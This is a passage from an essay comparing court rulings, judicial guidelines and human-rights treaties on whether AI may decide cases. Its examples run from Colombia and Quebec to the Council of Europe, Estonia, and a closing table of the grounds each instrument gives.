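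The court based its general rule on the right to a "natural judge", the judge whom the law designates in advance. It held that this judge must be human because Colombia's present institutions and laws do not provide for a machine judge. AI therefore cannot replace the judge, even in simple cases. Under the ruling's headnote, interpreting the facts and evidence and giving reasons are also reserved for human judges (Corte Constitucional, 2024). Judges may still use AI to manage files, or to correct and summarise texts under their supervision.

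The court's objection that the legal system had not provided for a machine judge rests on current law, so it would no longer apply if Colombia's Congress created one. But the court also forbade the "substitution of human rationality", which sounds like an objection in principle. The bulletin doesn't explain what a machine that reasoned correctly would lack, so it is unclear whether this second objection could override such a statute.

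The same right to due process came up in a later criminal case. Before closing arguments in the trial of a man accused of sexual offences against a child, his lawyers found a draft conviction in the digital court file. The draft assessed the evidence, sentenced him to 18 years and showed signs of AI, according to El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial*. Colombia's Supreme Court ruled in his favour to protect his rights to due process and an impartial trial. The timing seems worse than the technology, because a judge who wrote a conviction by hand before hearing the defence would have wronged him just as much. But software makes it much easier to prepare a conviction early.

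### Describing and judging in Quebec

Quebec's courts adopted stricter, more detailed rules two years later. In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a judge's decision cited nonexistent cases, which made the courts more anxious to finish the rules, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026). The province's chief judges signed them on 31 August as Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*.

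Under these guidelines, judges should not use generative AI for legal reasoning, analysing facts, weighing evidence, assessing credibility, choosing the outcome or drafting any of the reasons. This rules out the method in Shenzhen, where the judge chooses the outcome and a model writes the reasons for it. It also rules out asking a chatbot to polish a draft judgment, though judges may use AI to correct or translate their other writing. They may also use it to find information in a particular document, put facts they have already identified in chronological order, or summarise a witness's testimony.

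Software may summarise what somebody said, and in what order, but only the judge may decide what is relevant or credible. Yet any summary involves choices about relevance. If the parking driver speaks for twenty minutes and the software's half-page summary doesn't mention her son's inhaler, the summary treats the inhaler as irrelevant, even though it expresses no opinion. The guidelines require the judge to check the summary against the recording, a transcript or her own notes, and the chief judges acknowledge that this may cancel out the time saved.

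The chief judges are cautious because they think generative AI "possesses neither judgment nor conscience", answers to nobody and cannot understand the human context of a case. It is also opaque, and the courts have no secure system of their own. A good enough product would solve the last two problems. But the guidelines forbid judges to delegate any part of a decision to AI, however sophisticated it becomes, so the chief judges evidently think some problem would remain. They describe judging as "intrinsically human" because it requires deliberation, respect for dignity and moral responsibility. This is close to John Tasioulas's argument, but the chief judges assert it without answering the objections to it.

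The chief judges expect to revise the guidelines as technology changes. They could let judges use AI for more research and summarising while permanently banning them from delegating decisions to it. Despite their firm language, the guidelines are only recommendations, as the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026) confirms, presumably because the courts hesitated to order independent judges to work in a particular way.

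A Quebec court has enforced a similar rule against an arbitrator. The Tribune reports that Judge Martin Sheehan ruled against an award by Michel Jeanniot because its legal argument rested entirely on authorities that did not exist. Sheehan held that an arbitrator cannot delegate his decision to anyone else, and certainly not to a language model. That objection would hold even if the model stopped inventing authorities, because the parties appointed Jeanniot and would have had the same complaint if he had passed the file to a brilliant colleague. The rule would not stop two parties from appointing an AI themselves, if the law allowed it.

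### Different reasons for different tasks

The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, issued guidelines on generative AI in courts in December 2025. The guidelines distinguish tasks that AI cannot yet do from those it should never do.

In its guidelines, the Council of Europe advises against using AI for cases that need a new interpretation of the law, saying that AI has no real understanding of what is true or false. This reason is technical and may not last. The Council gives a similar reason for not using AI for constitutional review, in which a court decides whether a law is compatible with the constitution or with treaties. But it adds that humans would have to keep this task even if AI became capable of it, because such review affects how citizens have chosen to govern themselves.

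This is a reason of principle, and a good one for a case like *Brown v. Board of Education*. But it may cover more than it was meant to. Ordinary courts in Europe routinely apply the European Convention on Human Rights. A tenant facing eviction can argue that losing her flat would violate her right to respect for her home, and the judge must then decide whether the eviction complies with the Convention. If a human has to decide every such argument, then human judges will have to do a large part of a housing court's work.

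For other tasks, the guidelines depend on the type of case. They require "full human judicial intervention" in any case that involves fundamental rights, children or imprisonment, with AI providing only technical support. Tests of new tools should begin with payment orders, small fixed sums, standard fines and undisputed wage claims, where all the evidence is in documents, and a judge must still approve every output.

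Several of the other rules address problems that have already arisen elsewhere. Judges should be able to reject a recommendation without justifying themselves, whereas a Chinese judge must explain a sentence that triggers a warning. Developers should not make a judicial model as persuasive as possible. The state should compensate people its AI harms and not use the system's complexity as an excuse.

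One safeguard may be impossible to satisfy. The guidelines would allow courts to use only "interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making processes". No language model does this yet, so a strict reading would exclude nearly all the systems the guidelines are about. Under a looser reading, a written explanation would be enough, but that explanation may be false.

UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, published guidelines for courts in the same month. They contain 15 principles and emphasise human oversight and the ability to audit AI systems, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025). Digital Watch mentions false AI-generated arguments before the English High Court as the kind of misuse the guidelines should prevent. The guidelines are meant as a benchmark for national rules and do not bind courts.

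In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in India, told the state's district judges not to use AI to reach any finding, order or judgment, because responsibility for a judgment lies entirely with the judge. That reason is based on the judge's role, so it would still apply if the software improved.

### Whether a tribunal must be a person

Courts can withdraw their own guidelines, so people who want lasting protection look to human rights treaties. Article 6 of the European Convention entitles everyone to a fair hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, uses almost the same words and adds that the tribunal must be "competent". Neither article explicitly requires human judges, because governments had no reason to specify this when they adopted the treaties in 1950 and 1966.

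Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, says in *Independence of judges and lawyers* (2025) that the right to such a tribunal requires access to a human judge. She reports that the judges she consulted agreed that AI must never make final decisions, but gave different reasons. Some thought family cases needed human understanding. Others thought only a human verdict could respect a criminal defendant's dignity, and others thought AI cannot give a reasoned decision because it cannot reason.

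The last reason is technical, and much of it disappears if we assume the flaws are repaired. The argument from dignity would remain. Satterthwaite also quotes a 2025 ruling in which Pakistan's Supreme Court traced the legitimacy of justice to the belief that "a fellow human has truly listened, understood and acted with conscience". It is unclear from the wording whether this belief also has to be true.

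Her report, which the United Nations (2025) published that July, is influential but does not bind governments. She also does not demand a human decision in every case. She writes that people with small claims, who may depend heavily on the money, "should not be required to forfeit" a human decision, which leaves room for them to give it up willingly. "Access to a human judge" could perhaps mean an appeal to one.

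In *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human"), Górski reaches the same conclusion from the treaties. He argues that Articles 6 and 14 already require a human judge by implication, because human judges bring qualities such as reasoned judgment and empathy to a trial. He would also like the requirement made explicit. This is consistent with his argument, because treaties often leave out what everybody takes for granted, and writing it down becomes useful once somebody questions it.

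Both sides of the debate over AI judges can draw on *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that a tribunal must consist of judges chosen on merit, which includes both technical competence and moral integrity. Software could be competent, but it is hard to see what moral integrity would mean for it. However, the case concerned the irregular appointment of an Icelandic judge, and the court had no reason to consider machines.

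In *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988), the same court had defined a tribunal by its function, as a body that decides questions within its competence by applying rules of law after a set procedure. A program could do that, so on this reading a parliament could establish a machine tribunal by statute. The remaining questions would be whether it was independent, impartial and fair. Sir Geoffrey Vos doubts that anything less than legislation could take away a person's right to a human decision, but he leaves open what such legislation might do.

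The statute would have to specify not only the product but also who may change it and how cases reach it. If the supplier could replace the model overnight, the tribunal hearing a case might no longer be the one parliament established. Control over how cases are assigned can matter even when the judges are human, as Poland shows. The government there uses software to assign cases to judges at random, but has not published its source code. Anyone who could rig that software could choose the judge for a case against the government without replacing any judges. A Warsaw court has asked the EU's Court of Justice to examine the system, after a single draw gave one judge 56 cases and others few or none.

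### First decision by machine, appeal to a person

The treaties may also allow a compromise in which a machine makes the first decision and a human judge can rehear the whole case. In 1978 Abdulbaki Öztürk drove into a parked car in Germany, and an administrative authority fined him. He complained to the European Court of Human Rights about having to pay for an interpreter, and in 1984 the court held that a government may let officials punish minor offences as long as the person can take the decision to a proper tribunal. If an official who is not a judge can make the first decision, perhaps a machine could too, without violating a right to a human judge. The court has been stricter about serious criminal charges, where the first trial must normally meet the full fair-trial standard.

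Britain's Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 allows something close to conviction by machine. A person who pleads guilty online to certain minor offences can choose an automatic conviction and a fixed penalty, without any magistrate considering the case. The Act is evidence that a parliament can take the human out of a criminal conviction, but only where there is almost nothing left to decide, since the defendant has admitted the offence and the law has set the penalty. A magistrates' court can still undo the conviction if it turns out to be unjust.

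Britain also loosened its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. People no longer have a right to avoid having software alone make most important decisions about them, but organisations must tell them about the decision and let them respond, ask for a human and contest the result. Stricter limits remain where the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

Other governments are moving in a similar direction more cautiously. Satterthwaite reports that some have begun or considered automating decisions, under a human judge's supervision, in large groups of similar cases such as airline passengers' complaints. In Brazil, where over 80 million cases await judgment, a system called VICTOR helps assess whether the Supreme Court can admit an appeal. It does in a few seconds what took a person 44 minutes on average. This screening stage can end an appeal, because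 the court will not rule on one it doesn't admit.

### Estonia's robot judge

People who expect AI judges soon often cite Estonia as already having one. The story comes from a March 2019 Wired article, which reported that the Ministry of Justice had asked the government's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design a "robot judge" for claims under €7,000. The parties would upload their documents, the software would decide, and the loser could appeal to a human.

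In February 2022 the ministry published a denial titled "Estonia does not develop AI Judge", in which it called the article misleading and said the country's public sector had never had such a project, or even the ambition. The ministry did want to automate some steps in court procedure, including parts of the payment order process, in which a creditor claims a sum and the court orders payment if the debtor doesn't object. That process involves about as little judging as an English default judgment. Estonia's plans are therefore no evidence that a machine can decide contested cases, or that a European court would accept one that did.

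### The rules side by side

The table sorts the instruments by their stated grounds, which are not always the best grounds available. In Europe, the binding laws reserve the least for human judges. A national statute can create an exception to Article 22 of the GDPR, and the AI Act's clearest sentence on the subject is in a recital. Quebec's courts and the Council of Europe wrote much firmer but non-binding rules.

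| Instrument | Task reserved for humans | Ground given | Kind of ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (2016) | Decisions with serious effects, subject to three exceptions | Mainly errors and discrimination, in a recital | Technical |
| EU AI Act (2024) | The final decision, in a recital; oversight of high-risk tools, in Article 14 | Bias, errors and opacity for the high-risk rules; none for the final decision | Technical, or unstated |
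| Colombia, T-323 (2024) | Interpreting facts and evidence, giving reasons, deciding | Present law has no machine judge; AI must not replace human rationality | Institutional, with a principle left unexplained |
| Kerala High Court policy (2025) | Findings, orders and judgments | The judge is responsible for them | Institutional |
| Treaty right to a tribunal, as Satterthwaite reads it (2025) | Access to a human judge | Human understanding, dignity, AI's inability to reason | Mostly in principle; the last is technical |
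| Council of Europe guidelines (2025) | New interpretations of the law | AI does not understand what is true | Technical |
| Council of Europe guidelines (2025) | Constitutional and treaty review | Citizens' choice of how to govern themselves | In principle |
| UNESCO guidelines (2025) | Oversight of AI in courts | Preventing misuse, such as false arguments | Technical and institutional |
| Quebec guidelines (2026) | Legal reasoning, evidence, credibility, outcome, reasons | No conscience or accountability; opacity; no approved tool | All three |
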